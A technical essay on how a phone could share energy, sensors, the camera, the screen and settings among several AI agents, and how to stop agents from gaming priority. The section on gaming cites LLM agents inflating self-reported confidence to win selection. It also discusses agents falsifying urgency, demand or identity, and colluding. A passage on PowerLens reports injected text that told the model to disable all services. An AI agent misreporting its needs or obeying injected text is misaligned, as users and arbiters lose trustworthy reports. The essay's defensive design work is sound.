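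But the rule also blocks most of the work proactive agents exist to do. The mail sorter couldn't rank the morning's messages before the user opened it. The user would have to keep the photo indexer on the screen for three and a half hours for it to index 5,000 pictures. The rule would even stop some reactive work. If a user asked for a comparison of forty hotels and then opened a chat app, the comparison would stop even though the user still wanted it.

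The restriction on phones that are charging is the hardest to justify, because battery use is then a minor concern and at night nobody is waiting for the NPU. The rule also gives developers a reason to use their own models, which take up more memory and fall outside AICore's quotas. Whether the phone maker's own agents have to follow the rule also matters to rival developers.

Apple's approach leaves more room for proactive agents but makes them unreliable. Without access to the limit, an agent may use up its requests on minor messages and have none left for an important one. A better rule would probably combine parts of both approaches by allowing unrestricted use in the foreground, generous use while charging, and a small published energy budget for everything else. Google seems to have the accounting this requires, since Gaymond said AICore can attribute battery use to individual apps.

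### Stopping runs that are likely to fail

Any energy budget lasts longer if agents use less of it on failed attempts. *AGENTSTOP* (Pham, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) measured this waste on an Apple laptop with an M1 Max chip. A coding agent using a 30-billion-parameter model failed on 81% of 500 programming tasks. A failed run used 3.0 watt-hours on average, twice as much as a successful one and more than the example phone's agents are allowed to use in a day.

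AgentStop tries to recognise such runs early. After a chosen step, it collects three kinds of evidence:

- the ten lowest probabilities that the model gave to the tokens it wrote in each step, because low values suggest uncertainty
- the number of tokens written in each step, because a struggling agent often writes more
- the overlap between one step and the next, because repetition suggests that the agent is going in circles

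A small classifier made of decision trees and trained on earlier runs then estimates the chance that the run will succeed, and AgentStop ends the run if that chance is below a threshold. Each estimate uses less than 0.01 milliwatt-hours, a negligible amount of energy.

AgentStop is not a very accurate classifier. Given one successful run and one failed run, it ranks them correctly about 60 to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even so, Pham and colleagues report that it cut wasted energy by 15 to 20% and lost less than 5% of the tasks the agent would otherwise have completed. On questions that required several web pages, stopping after step 5 saved 22% and lowered the share of correct answers from 62% to 61%. These figures count as waste any run that AgentStop ended but that would have succeeded, so an overly strict threshold can increase waste, as it did in some settings.

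Simpler measures came close to matching AgentStop. Telling the agent to keep its reasoning concise saved 17.5% of the wasted energy but lost 3.3% of the successful answers, while AgentStop lost 1.6%. Giving the agent a tool to end its own run saved 17.1% but lost 6.5%. In the coding tests, no run that went past 60 steps succeeded, so a plain step limit would have prevented some waste without a classifier. Pham and colleagues excluded those later steps from their savings figures.

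It's less clear that AgentStop would help on a phone. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the classifier did no better than guessing, and the example phone's 3-billion-parameter model is much closer to that size than to 30 billion. A classifier trained on one of the two models also failed on the other, though it worked reasonably well on a different set of questions. A shared system model would reduce this problem, because the phone's maker could train and update the classifiers along with the model.

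The savings are also simulated. The researchers ran each task to the end and calculated what stopping earlier would have saved. None of the tasks involved sending messages or buying anything, so the tests don't cover the duplicate orders that can result when an agent is stopped at the wrong moment.

### A language model as the arbiter

A classifier that detects when an agent is struggling can't detect that the user needs a train ticket tonight, but a language model with access to the user's calendar might. Feng and colleagues tested a related idea with PowerLens, a system that uses a language model to adjust a phone's power settings to suit what the user is doing.

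PowerLens controls 18 settings, including screen brightness, processor speed, location accuracy and the number of background processes. When the user switches apps, and otherwise every five minutes, it makes four calls to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that runs in the cloud. These calls identify the user's activity from the text and layout of the screen, propose new settings, check them against rules, and write the commands that apply the new settings. One rule keeps location accuracy high during navigation.

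PowerLens also learns from corrections. If the user turns the brightness back up, it stops adjusting it for the rest of the session. If the user makes the same correction on three days, PowerLens saves this as a lasting preference.

Feng and colleagues compared PowerLens with three alternatives on a OnePlus phone:

| Method | Energy saved relative to standard Android | Match with user preferences | Actions that broke a safety rule |
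|---|---|---|---|
| Android's Battery Saver | 4.6% | 48.3% | 0.8% |
| Fixed rules for each type of app | 19.9% | 63.5% | 1.2% |
| One language-model prompt, without memory or checks | 48.4% | 52.1% | 12.5% |
| PowerLens | 38.8% | 81.7% | 0.6% |

The single prompt saved the most energy, partly by turning off location and dimming the screen when the user needed them. The rule check is just as important in PowerLens itself, where 17.0% of actions broke a rule without it.

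This test used the preferences of five invented users, and another language model generated their ideal settings. Ten people also used PowerLens for two weeks. They reversed 25.7% of its changes on the first day and 4.9% on the last, and eight of them thought their battery lasted longer. This is encouraging, but the study had no comparison group. PowerLens needs root access, which gives it control that phone makers normally withhold from apps, and it sends information about the screen to a cloud service. It sets the phone's power policy, so the 38.8% doesn't show how well a language model would divide energy among competing agents.

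An arbiter that worked this way would be far too slow for some decisions. PowerLens took 12.2 seconds per decision, more than twice as long as the whole coffee-machine answer. It used only about 0.5% of the phone's battery a day, but that excludes the energy the cloud model used. For each decision, the model read about 7,400 tokens and wrote 1,100, which would take 65 seconds and 420 joules on the example phone. At 80 decisions a day, the number Feng and colleagues assume, the arbiter would use 9.4 watt-hours, which is half the battery and far more than the 1.9 watt-hour budget it would manage.

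Text can also mislead a language model. When Feng and colleagues inserted instructions such as an order to disable all services, 24.5% of actions broke a rule without PowerLens's check and 1.6% with it. An arbiter that read agents' explanations of why they needed more energy would face this risk all the time. PowerLens's check is also a language-model call, and the researchers rejected GPT-4o-mini for the system because it applied the wrong rules at this stage. Ordinary code would more safely enforce limits such as a minimum location accuracy.

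*Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, describes a better division of labour, in which the model chooses new settings every few seconds or minutes and a much faster controller acts on them in between. Such a system can stay stable if the controller copes well with disturbances and the model's errors have a known limit. It can drift further when those errors are larger or the model's decisions are further apart. *Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources* (2026) describes a system that limits the model's role further. The model writes one configuration for each goal, and a deterministic controller then makes every decision.

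On a phone, the user could say "keep enough charge for my train ticket tonight". A language model would turn this into a reserve of 2.25 watt-hours at six o'clock, shrinking to nothing by half past ten, and show it to the user for approval. Ordinary code would then enforce the reserve, within fixed limits that the model couldn't change. Even if the model used as many tokens as a PowerLens decision, translating the request would use only 0.6% of a full charge. Language models are probably useful for turning requests into settings, but they shouldn't decide which agent runs next.

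### Waiting, saving up and moving to the cloud

The easiest way to handle large jobs is to wait until the phone is charging, and the photo index would fit into one night. Heat still limits how fast the indexer can work, since charging also warms the phone. *EnerInfer* gives 42°C as an example of a comfort limit for the back of a phone. That limit matters less at night, when nobody is holding the phone, but the arbiter should still slow the work down if the battery gets hot.

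Some work can't wait for the phone to charge, such as catching a one-day sale or detecting a fall. Deadlines let the arbiter identify such work. If a job's deadline is later than the next expected charge, the job waits, and otherwise it draws on the agent's budget. The mail sorter could finish just before the user gets up, while the phone is still plugged in, and the health monitor would run on battery whenever it has to. The arbiter would have to predict when the user will charge the phone, which is easy for someone who does so every night and much harder for someone who tops up in the car. Agents could also gain by claiming earlier deadlines than they need, so the user or the arbiter should set deadlines wherever possible.

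Saved credits suit work that comes in bursts. If the price watcher used little energy all week, it could use more on the day of a big sale. Android once contained such a system, The Android Resource Economy (TARE). Apps paid for background work with credits, but the app the user was actively using paid nothing. According to Android's design notes, the price of an action normally had to cover what it cost the system.

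Saved credits can drain the battery if many agents spend them at once. If the four agents on the example phone each saved five days' budget and spent it on the same day, they would use 9.5 watt-hours, half the battery. TARE originally capped the total number of credits that apps could hold. Adams, in *Implementing TIP1*, replaced this with a cap on the credits that all apps together could spend between charges. The new cap fell as the battery drained, and a shrinking budget of this kind would have saved the train ticket. It also let apps save independently of one another while still protecting the user's battery.

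Google later removed TARE from Android, in Murray's *JobScheduler: remove TARE*. TARE is therefore useful as a design, but it isn't evidence that credits work in practice. Credits also require developers to understand prices and balances, which they don't need to do when background work just waits for the charger.

Moving work to the cloud relieves the battery most directly, although the phone still uses some energy to send and receive data. It may also reduce total energy use. Guégain (2026), in *The Battery Price of edge AI*, tested 18 models on two phones and a server, and found that the phones used about three times as much energy as a server that processed requests in batches. On an iPhone, the mail sorter would also need the cloud to process a 12,000-token email thread at once, because Apple's on-device model can handle only 4,096 tokens at a time, including the answer, while the version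 on Apple's servers can handle about 32,000. But using the servers requires a connection and sends the user's mail off the phone.

Cloud models have quotas too. Apple plans to limit the use of its server models, including by third-party apps, and to sell additional access. In *What signal should drive fallback for PrivateCloudComputeLanguageModel?*, a developer testing those servers was cut off after 786 requests in a day, while the system's status reading still showed usage below the limit. Requests were still failing 40 minutes later, and the next attempt, after about 20 hours, succeeded. Another developer reached a limit after about 450 requests.

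The first developer believed this allowance belonged to the user and was shared across all of Apple's AI features. If so, one agent could exhaust it for the others. A price watcher that checked a hundred shops an hour from midnight would reach 786 requests before eight in the morning. Both developers designed their apps to fall back on the on-device model at that point, so the work would start using the phone's battery again without warning. The arbiter therefore also needs a budget for cloud requests, and a limit on what agents may do on the phone once they have used it up.

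## Sensors, the screen and settings that agents cannot all control at once

An arbiter can split an energy budget in any proportion, but its options for sharing a sensor, the screen or a setting depend on how agents use it. Many agents can read the same stream of data at once, such as motion, location and sometimes sound. Only one agent at a time can direct the camera, which has a single aim and mode, or control the visible screen. Two agents may also need the same setting in opposite states, as when one turns on do not disturb and another turns it off.

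### Streams with several readers

Suppose the health monitor requests 100 motion readings a second, each delivered within a tenth of a second, to detect falls. The mail sorter uses the same sensor to hold back notifications while the user is driving. It needs only 5 readings a second, and they can arrive up to 10 seconds late.

Android runs the sensor once for both. It uses the highest sampling rate and the shortest delay that any app has requested, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Sensor stack*. Both agents therefore get 100 readings a second, 20 times as many as the mail sorter requested.

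A second reader adds almost nothing to the sensor's own power use, but delivering readings with little delay can use much more energy. For the mail sorter alone, the sensor could store ten seconds of readings and wake the main processor six times a minute. The health monitor's request raises that to 600 times a minute. An arbiter with energy budgets should count the energy used by the extra wakeups against the health monitor's budget. Many phones also have a sensor hub, a small chip that can process readings while the main processor sleeps, and the first check for a fall could run there.

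Extra readings can also reveal more than an agent needs, because fast motion data can pick up the vibrations of speech. The source code of AICP, a modified version of Android, limits ordinary apps to 200 readings a second and requires a special permission for more. That limit is 40 times what the mail sorter needs. The arbiter could give the mail sorter only every twentieth of the 100 readings or, better, just the answer "driving" or "not driving". Likewise, the price watcher needs only the fact that the user has entered a shop, not the route they took.

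An agent can also keep its most revealing sensor off until a simpler one detects something worth checking. *ProAgent* (2025), a system for agents that offer help unprompted, gathers sensor data on demand. A health monitor built this way could track motion all day and turn on the microphone only after a jolt, though it would miss changes in breathing that involve no movement.

The microphone is a stream too, but Android restricts sharing it. Before Android 10, the first app to start recording kept the microphone until it stopped, and other apps got an error. Newer versions use priorities. Android Developers' *Sharing audio input* describes how preinstalled assistants and accessibility services generally rank above apps the user has installed, visible apps above background ones, and privacy-sensitive recording above other recording. Two ordinary apps never receive sound at the same time. If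 both are in the background and otherwise equal, the one that started last receives the sound.

If the health monitor is an ordinary app and the price watcher starts listening after it, the monitor gets silence and may mistake that for a quiet room, which could be dangerous. Android can notify an app that it has been silenced, so the monitor should check for this and warn the user. The monitor also gets silence during phone calls unless it is an accessibility service.

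Android Open Source Project's *Concurrent capture* explains that Android silences the app that loses the microphone, instead of refusing it, so that the app can get the microphone back later without restarting. The hardware has to support several recordings at once, so the restriction on ordinary apps is more a privacy policy than a technical limit. An arbiter could make an exception for a fall detector that the user has approved.

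### Several wake words on one chip

A wake word is a phrase such as "Hey Google" that activates a voice agent, so the device has to listen for it all day. On Android, a small model runs on a digital signal processor, a low-power chip for sound, and a larger model on the main processor checks each possible match.

Other companies' apps have not had access to the low-power chip. Nibeaudeau (2026), a developer for the smart-home software Home Assistant, reports in *A big win for Android interoperability* that running wake-word detection on the main processor raised battery use from about 1% to 15%. If these are percentages of a full charge, the example phone would use 2.85 watt-hours listening for one wake word, which is more than its agents' daily budget of 1.9 watt-hours.

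Several wake words can share a low-power chip because each needs only a tiny model. ESPHome's *Micro Wake Word*, software for small home devices, shows how this works:

1. The device converts the sound into a description of its frequencies, updated every 10 milliseconds. All the models can use the same description.
2. Each model estimates the probability that its own phrase is being spoken.
3. The software averages each model's recent estimates, five of them in the example settings, so that one brief noise doesn't trigger it.
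4. If an average passes the model's threshold, 97% in the same example, the software reports which phrase it detected, and the device can start the matching agent.

The example model uses about 23 KB of working memory, so three would need under 70 KB, plus space for their parameters. The ESP32, a cheap microcontroller, can run three at once, according to Home Assistant's *Voice Chapter 7* (2024). Home Assistant's *Voice Chapter 11* (2025) introduced support for two wake words per device, each with its own assistant. One assistant can handle simple commands locally while the other sends harder questions to a cloud model.

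Each extra wake phrase brings its own false alarms, and raising the threshold to prevent them makes the device miss more real calls. The chip can also run out of places. The Android Open Source Project's *Sound Trigger* says that detection stops when a more important use needs the hardware, and that the app can restart it afterwards. In Android's source code, Ben-Tsvi (2021) notes that the layer controlling the hardware may also reject a new model because it is busy. The arbiter therefore needs a rule for which agents get a place. It seems sensible to choose the agents the user calls most often and give the rest a button on the screen. This rule will matter more once Google has to let several companies' wake words run at once on Android, which the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* requires by August 2028.

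Two agents may also respond to the same sentence. If the user says "Hey Google, what is Alexa?", the word "Alexa" should not wake a second agent. Amazon's *Baseline Guidance Summary*, part of a design guide for devices with several voice agents, recommends ignoring other wake words while one agent is receiving a request. Once that agent starts speaking, the user can interrupt it with another agent's wake word. An agent can't wake another by saying the other agent's name, and the recording goes only to the agent the user called.

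These rules don't cover the case where two models mistake the same sound for their own phrases. Comparing their probabilities is unreliable if different companies trained the models, because 98% from one may indicate a weaker match than 97% from the other. The arbiter could instead run its own second-stage check on both phrases, and ask the user which agent they meant if the result is still close. Amazon's *Customer Choice and Agent Invocation* recommends choosing wake words that sound distinct to avoid the problem. If the user presses a button, the device maker or the user decides in advance which agent answers.

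Sometimes the right agent answers on the wrong device. In *Competitive Wakeup Scheme for Distributed Devices* (2020), every device on the home network measures how loudly it heard the wake word. One device compares the measurements, after correcting for differences between microphones, and picks the device that heard it loudest to answer. In *End-to-end Alexa Device Arbitration*, Barber, Fan and Zhang (2021) used simulated rooms to train and test a model that finds the nearest device from a compact description of the sound at each one. The nearest device is a reasonable guess in a kitchen with two speakers, but less so when the user is typing on a laptop with a phone beside it.

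### Leases on the camera

The price watcher needs the rear camera focused on a barcode, while the health monitor needs a steady view of the user. The same picture can't serve both, so the arbiter has to lend the camera to one agent at a time.

A lease suits this well because it expires even if the agent crashes. Its length should depend on how long the agent takes between actions. If each step takes 5 seconds, as the coffee-machine answer did, a 2-second lease would expire while the model was still working. With a 10-second lease, the agent can renew after each step, and if it crashes, others wait at most 10 seconds for the camera.

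A paused agent may not notice that its lease has ended, and could then zoom or switch cameras while another agent is taking a picture. To prevent this, the arbiter can number the leases and reject any command with an old number. It should also reset the zoom and mode between agents.

Agents with equal claims can wait in a queue, but the user shouldn't have to. If the user opens the camera app while an agent is using the camera, the arbiter should end the agent's lease at once, keep any pictures the agent has taken and put its request back at the front of the queue.

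### Deadlock

Leases on single devices are not enough when an agent needs two of them. Suppose each agent keeps what it has until it finishes:

| Time | Health monitor | Price watcher |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Gets the microphone | |
| 1 s | | Gets the camera to read a label |
| 2 s | Detects a thud, requests the camera and waits | |
| 3 s | | Requests the microphone for a spoken question and waits |

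Each agent is now waiting for the other and neither can finish, which is called a deadlock. If the agents hold the devices on leases, the deadlock ends when one lease expires, but they may repeat the same requests and get stuck again. The arbiter could also give the camera to the health monitor because a possible fall is more urgent, but deciding by priority wouldn't help if the two agents had equal priority.

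Requiring agents to request devices in a fixed order prevents the deadlock. Suppose the order is microphone, camera, screen, and an agent may request only devices that come after all those it already holds. The price watcher needs both the microphone and the camera, so it has to request the microphone first. The health monitor has the microphone, so the price watcher waits without taking the camera. The camera is therefore free when the thud comes, and the health monitor can use it. The price watcher gets both devices after the health monitor releases them.

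The rule works for any number of agents. Of the devices in use, one comes last in the order. The agent holding it can request only later devices, which are all free, so it can always continue. Once it finishes, the same argument applies to the remaining agents.

This rule suits agents less well than ordinary programs because agents often discover what they need as they work. If the user asks a question aloud while the price watcher has the camera, the price watcher has to release the camera, request the microphone and then request the camera again. It keeps the picture it has taken but may lose its place.

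The order also doesn't prevent starvation, since a health monitor that listens all day would keep the price watcher waiting. Letting both agents read the microphone as a stream removes that wait and, in this example, the deadlock.

### Priority inversion

Even a single shared resource can make an urgent task wait for a much less urgent one. This happened to NASA's Pathfinder lander, which began restarting its computer within days of landing on Mars in 1997.

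A low-priority task that collected weather data had locked a shared part of the software, which a high-priority task also needed to distribute data around the spacecraft. The high-priority task should have waited only briefly, but medium-priority tasks that didn't need the lock kept interrupting the weather task before it could release the lock. When the high-priority task missed its deadline, a safety check restarted the computer. Engineers reproduced the fault on a copy of the system on Earth and sent the lander a change that turned on priority inheritance.

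When an urgent task needs something that a less urgent task holds, priority inheritance temporarily gives the holder the urgent task's priority. The weather task could then run ahead of the medium-priority tasks, release the lock and return to its usual priority. Lottery scheduling has a similar effect when a waiting task lends its tickets to the task it is waiting for.

On the example phone, the same problem can involve two resources. Suppose the price watcher has photographed a label and keeps the camera until the NPU has read the picture, in case it needs another photo. Reading takes 2 seconds, but the NPU has just started a 15-second thread for the mail sorter. The user is waiting for that thread, and the mail sorter has higher priority than the price watcher. If the health monitor now needs the camera, it waits 17 seconds without priority inheritance. A new 10-second lease would limit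 the wait to 10 seconds. With priority inheritance on the NPU, the price watcher interrupts the mail sorter, and the health monitor waits about 2 seconds.

Taking the camera away immediately would be even better, since that does no harm. Priority inheritance is more useful when the arbiter can't safely interrupt the holder, for example when an agent is halfway through submitting a payment. But it only speeds up work done on the phone itself. If the agent is waiting for a shop's server, a higher priority makes no difference, so the arbiter still needs a time limit.

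### A separate screen for each agent

The arbiter can avoid most queues for the screen by giving agents virtual displays, which exist only in software. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) modified Android to do this in *AOHP*. Android normally ties an app's activity to the physical display. With a virtual display, the price watcher can open a shop's app, scroll and tap while the user reads messages on the physical one.

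AOHP also reduces how often agents need a picture of the screen. It gives them direct commands, streams of events such as notifications, and structured descriptions of apps' buttons and text, so they use the rendered screen only when necessary. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) compares coding agents that operate Android entirely by command line with agents that work from screenshots.

Zhao and colleagues gave the OpenClaw agent 30 tasks in real apps. It fully completed 13 on standard Android and 20 on AOHP. The 11 tasks it completed on both took a total of 33.9 minutes on Android and 18.9 on AOHP. These gains reflect all of AOHP's changes together. They attribute the time saved mainly to AOHP's simpler ways of handling files, app controls and events, not to running work in parallel. The experiment tested one agent on two systems, so it didn't measure how several agents compete with each other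 or with a person using the phone.

Apps on separate displays share the same NPU, battery and cameras. Every open app needs memory, and activity on one display can slow the other. Zhao and colleagues leave the scheduling of displays, background work and the user's activity to future research. *PhoneHarness* (2026), a system for running and testing phone agents, also treats virtual displays as a future direction, and proposes testing whether agents can finish tasks without disrupting the user's session.

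The harder conflicts are inside the apps. Suppose the user and the price watcher open the same shop on separate screens, but share an account and therefore a basket. If the user adds a coffee machine just as the agent checks out with a cheaper one, the order contains both. Login codes cause similar trouble. If two agents sign in to a service at once, the second code may cancel the first, or one agent may pick up the other's code.

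The arbiter could therefore lease accounts as well as devices, at least for actions that change something. AOHP allows product searches to run in parallel but requires the user's confirmation for a purchase. Two agents can safely read the same price, but before either pays, it should check that the basket still contains what it expects and stop if it doesn't. This check is necessary even when only one agent is running, because the user could change the basket from a laptop, which a lease on the phone can't prevent.

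### Settings that two agents want in opposite states

At ten o'clock, the mail sorter finds a meeting in the user's calendar and turns on do not disturb. The price watcher turns it off because a sale is about to start. Both agents are working correctly, but neither scheduling their access nor giving each a copy of the setting would satisfy both, because the phone can't be silent and audible at the same time.

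The simplest rule is that the last writer wins. Android uses a version of it when it gives the microphone to whichever of two equal background apps started last. The rule needs no information about the agents, but the result depends on chance timing. If both agents check and correct the setting every minute, it could change 120 times during an hour's meeting. If the mail sorter crashes after turning on do not disturb, the phone may stay silent all night.

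Fixed precedence is more predictable. The user's own choice could come first, then the health monitor, the mail sorter and the price watcher. The phone then stays silent during the meeting, even if the price watcher repeatedly requests sound. But a fixed ranking can be wrong on a particular day, perhaps because the user cares more about the sale than the meeting.

Asking the user handles such cases, but it interrupts them, and here the question would disturb the meeting. Someone who has fallen may not be able to answer. It works better to ask in advance, when the user can turn the answer into a lasting rule. How to ask without wearing people out is a separate problem of consent.

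A combination probably works best. Each agent would submit a request with a reason and an end time instead of changing the setting directly, and the arbiter would apply the highest-ranking request still in force. The mail sorter's request expires when the meeting ends at eleven, even if the mail sorter has crashed. If the sale runs until noon, the price watcher's request then takes effect, and the phone can announce the remaining bargains. When the user changes the setting by hand, that choice should override the agents until the user cancels it or until a time the user has chosen.

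A designer can sometimes prevent a conflict by leaving out a setting or narrowing what it does. Android doesn't let apps switch a motion sensor between high accuracy and low power, because two apps could ask for different modes at once and the system couldn't satisfy both. Do Not Disturb is too useful to leave out, but if it blocks messages and sale alerts while letting a fall alarm sound, the health monitor never needs to turn it off.

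## Stopping agents from gaming priority

Ranking requests by the reasons agents give works only if the reasons are true. If an agent can mark its own work urgent without penalty, it gains by doing so every time.

Suppose the mail sorter and the price watcher each submit a 10-second job at the same moment. The arbiter runs urgent jobs first and chooses at random between jobs with the same label. If the mail sorter marks its job normal, the price watcher can cut its average wait from 5 seconds to zero by claiming urgency. If the mail sorter claims urgency, the price watcher can cut its average wait from 10 seconds to 5 by doing the same. Claiming urgency saves 5 seconds either way, so both agents do it, and both wait 5 seconds on average, just as they would without labels.

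When agents mark routine jobs urgent, the user loses more than the agents do, because the label no longer identifies the job that can't wait. If a fall alarm is one of four 10-second jobs marked urgent, and the device runs them in random order, the alarm waits 15 seconds on average instead of going first.

An agent can end up gaming priority even if nobody intends it to. A developer who tests two versions of an agent and keeps the one users rate as faster will tend to keep the one that claims urgency more often.

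Language models exaggerate when their own reports decide who gets a scarce place. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of six agents, from which a coordinator selected two based on each agent's own estimate of the chance that its contribution was relevant. The study kept the contributions and the evidence fixed and changed only what the agents were told about rewards. When selection was rewarded and exaggeration carried no penalty, the estimates rose by 0.218 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 95.8% of the eligible agents moved past the cutoff for selection.

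Those agents reported confidence rather than urgency, and the researchers had told them how much they would gain by being selected. A price watcher without that information might exaggerate less, but its developer could easily provide the information.

### The precedent of "diehard" apps

Ordinary apps were getting around phones' resource limits well before agents arrived. Phone makers close background apps to save battery, and some developers respond by making their apps hard to close. In *Demystifying Diehard Android Apps*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2020) used a partly automated analysis to find out why the usual ways of ending an app could fail, and described 12 classes of techniques for evading Android's resource-saving measures. They then ran a detector on more than 80,000 apps from Google Play and found that about 21% used such techniques.

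That share may be different now, and it doesn't distinguish messaging apps trying to deliver messages on time from apps trying to keep collecting data. But with one app in five involved, designers of an arbiter should expect gaming from ordinary developers with ordinary commercial motives. These apps could evade the limits without stating anything false. Agents can do the same, and if the arbiter accepts their declarations, they can also gain priority by making false ones.

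### What an agent can falsify

| False information | Example | Rule that rewards it |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | The price watcher describes a routine check as a sale about to end | Priority or deadlines that agents declare themselves |
| Demand | An agent requests memory for three tasks as if they were one | Reservations based on stated needs |
| Identity | A company divides one agent into three | Equal shares for each agent |
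| Whether the user is waiting | The photo indexer labels its own work as a reply to the user | User-first scheduling that trusts the label |

A company can gain NPU time by splitting one agent into several if each agent gets an equal share, but not if each company gets an equal share. Suppose one company runs three agents, a rival runs one, and all four want as much NPU time as possible. The first company gets 75% with equal shares per agent and 50% with equal shares per company. If it installed seven more agents, its share would rise to 91% under the first rule and stay at 50% under the second.

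If each company gets one share, a developer with two business names could claim two. The arbiter therefore needs developer accounts that are hard to create, such as accounts tied to a verified business. Giving one share to each task that the user starts avoids the question of who owns each agent, but it gives agents a reason to pretend that the user started a task.

An agent can also gain priority by passing its work to a higher-ranked agent. For example, the price watcher might disguise a price check as a search for a receipt and hand it to the mail sorter, which ranks higher. The arbiter can prevent this by counting delegated work as the requesting agent's usage and running it at that agent's priority, similar to how lent tickets work in lottery scheduling.

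### Charging agents for the delay they cause

An arbiter can make false urgency unprofitable by charging each agent for the delay it causes the others. Suppose agents A, B and C each need the NPU for 10 seconds, and every second of waiting costs them 5, 3 and 1 credits respectively. Serving them in that order keeps the total waiting cost as low as possible, at 50 credits. For each agent, the arbiter then compares the others' waiting costs with what they would have been if that agent had not taken part:

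| Agent | Wait | Own waiting cost | Others' cost with it | Others' cost without it | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 s | 0 | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| B | 10 s | 30 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 20 s | 20 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

C goes last and delays nobody, so it pays nothing. If C falsely claims that waiting costs it 4 credits a second, it moves ahead of B. Its own waiting cost falls from 20 credits to 10, but B now waits 10 seconds longer at 3 credits a second, so C pays 30. The lie raises C's total cost from 20 credits to 40.

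Understating a cost doesn't help either. If A claims 2 instead of 5, it drops behind B and its charge falls from 40 to 10. But it now waits 10 seconds, which really costs it 50, so its total rises from 40 to 60.

Economists call these Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments. They work because of how the total cost to each agent adds up:

total cost = own waiting cost + others' cost with it − others' cost without it

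The agent's report can't change the last term. The first two terms add up to everyone's waiting cost, and the arbiter chooses the order that minimises this sum according to the reports. If the agent reports honestly, the arbiter minimises the agent's true total, so no false report can do better.

Harris, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Auctions*, apply the method to cloud servers that run language models. Most major providers sell priority in two or three fixed-price tiers, which reveal little about how much each customer minds waiting. In the auction, customers bid to move a request from the back of the queue to the front. The server still groups requests that begin with the same text so it can reuse their cache, and it uses the bids to order the groups and the requests within them.

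On one data-centre GPU, when the values of different requests were unrelated, the auction raised the total value to customers by 12% to 18.6% compared with processing requests in an order that ignored bids. The average time to the first token hardly changed. The tests used synthetic, honest bids, so they don't show whether real agents would bid honestly.

Budgets weaken the incentive to be honest. An agent that always bids its true value may run out of credits before its most important job arrives, so it has to scale its bids down. If agents scale down by different amounts, the order in which they are served no longer reflects their real needs. In a simulation by Harris and colleagues, bidding programs that managed budgets this way lowered the total value by about 10% on average. Credits that expire at midnight would cause the opposite problem, because an agent with credits left at 11:55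 loses nothing by spending them all on a trivial job.

Agents can also collude. In the example, B could agree to claim a waiting cost just above 1 instead of 3. The order would stay the same, but A's charge would fall from 40 to about 20, and the two could split the saving. If one company owns both agents, the arbiter can prevent this by billing them jointly, as the auction does with all of a customer's requests. Agreements between separate companies are harder to prevent, and Harris and colleagues leave them to future research.

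An honest bid also reflects how much a delay harms the agent's principal, which may be very different from how much it harms the user. A price watcher that earns a large commission could outbid a health monitor that earns nothing from detecting a fall. Real-money payments would therefore be a poor way to rank agents on a personal phone, even if every agent bid honestly.

### When it pays to state true needs

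False demand needs a different remedy. Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF) discourages one common form of it. DRF equalises the largest fraction that each agent holds of any resource. Its effect is clearest in comparison with proportional fairness, which maximises the product of the agents' allocations.

Suppose agent A's full workload needs half the NPU and all the memory, while B's needs all the NPU and half the memory. Proportional fairness and DRF both let each agent run two thirds of its workload. Now A claims to need two thirds of the NPU instead of half. Under proportional fairness, A can then run three quarters of its workload and B only half. *Multi-resource fairness* (2014) describes this manipulation. Under DRF, the false claim makes the NPU run out sooner, and each agent can run only 60% of its workload, so A gets less than if it had told the truth.

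Ghodsi and colleagues proved that DRF is strategy-proof, but the proof depends on assumptions that agents don't always meet. *No justified complaints* (2011) points out one of them, that all of an agent's tasks need the same mix of resources. An agent whose needs change as it works could exploit a rule that relies on a single statement of them. When agents have only a limited amount of work, DRF still keeps its incentive properties but becomes less efficient, according to *Fair and Efficient Allocations with Limited Demands* (2021).

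The proof also assumes that the arbiter can give an agent a fraction of a task. *Precomputed Dominant Resource Fairness* (Metin, 2025) shows how the guarantee fails when tasks must run whole. Suppose two agents on the example phone share 2,000 MB of memory and every task needs 500 MB. If both are honest, each runs two tasks. If B claims that its tasks need 1,500 MB each, DRF starts one task for each agent, which fills the memory. B then uses its 1,500 MB to run three real tasks, while A runs one.

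Measuring memory use wouldn't expose B, because B uses everything it requested. The arbiter would have to inspect the work to find that one declared task is really three, which Metin notes may be difficult. A limit of 500 MB per task would stop agents from bundling tasks this way, but it would also block an honest mail sorter whose 12,000-token thread needs a 1.38 GB cache. Metin proposes an approximation to DRF that favours smaller demands, which removes the gain from inflating them. Agents might then understate their needs, so that rule requires a minimum size.

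Switching to another rule also has drawbacks, because of the limits Parkes and colleagues proved for whole tasks. On a phone, though, the same agents compete repeatedly. If the arbiter keeps a running total of how much memory each agent has held and for how long, A will go first the next time memory becomes free. B's trick then gets it an early turn but not a permanently larger share.

DRF also does nothing about the other kinds of gaming. It ignores urgency, and a company with three agents still gets three shares unless the arbiter counts them as one.

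Some systems don't need a strategy-proof rule. *An Efficient and Fair Multi-Resource Allocation Mechanism for Heterogeneous Servers* (2017) leaves strategy-proofness out because the users of many private clouds cooperate. A phone might still need such a rule even if all its agents came from one company. If the company rewarded the team behind each agent for that agent's speed, the teams would have a reason to inflate their agents' claims.

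### Scheduling without money

An arbiter could also try to learn which jobs matter without charging anyone. Asking each agent to rate its jobs from 1 to 10 doesn't work, because an agent can always report 10, and one agent's 7 may not mean the same as another's. *Non-Monetary Mechanisms for Stochastic Scheduling via Sampled Pairwise Externality Compensation* (Lin, Onyeze and colleagues, October 2026) describes a more promising method. Each agent compares its jobs only with its own other jobs, and the arbiter tracks how its reports affect other agents.

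With four agents sharing an NPU, the method would work like this:

1. In each period, every agent reports how many of its waiting jobs belong to the most valuable quarter of the jobs it usually receives.
2. The arbiter considers the reports one at a time. It runs short simulations to estimate how many important jobs each other agent can now expect to complete, compared with what it could expect if the report had been a typical honest one.
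3. If a report lowers another agent's prospects, the arbiter adds the loss to the reporting agent's debt to that agent. If the report improves them, the debt falls.
4. An agent that owes any other agent more than a set limit has to take a time-out, during which the arbiter treats its report as zero until the debt falls below the limit.
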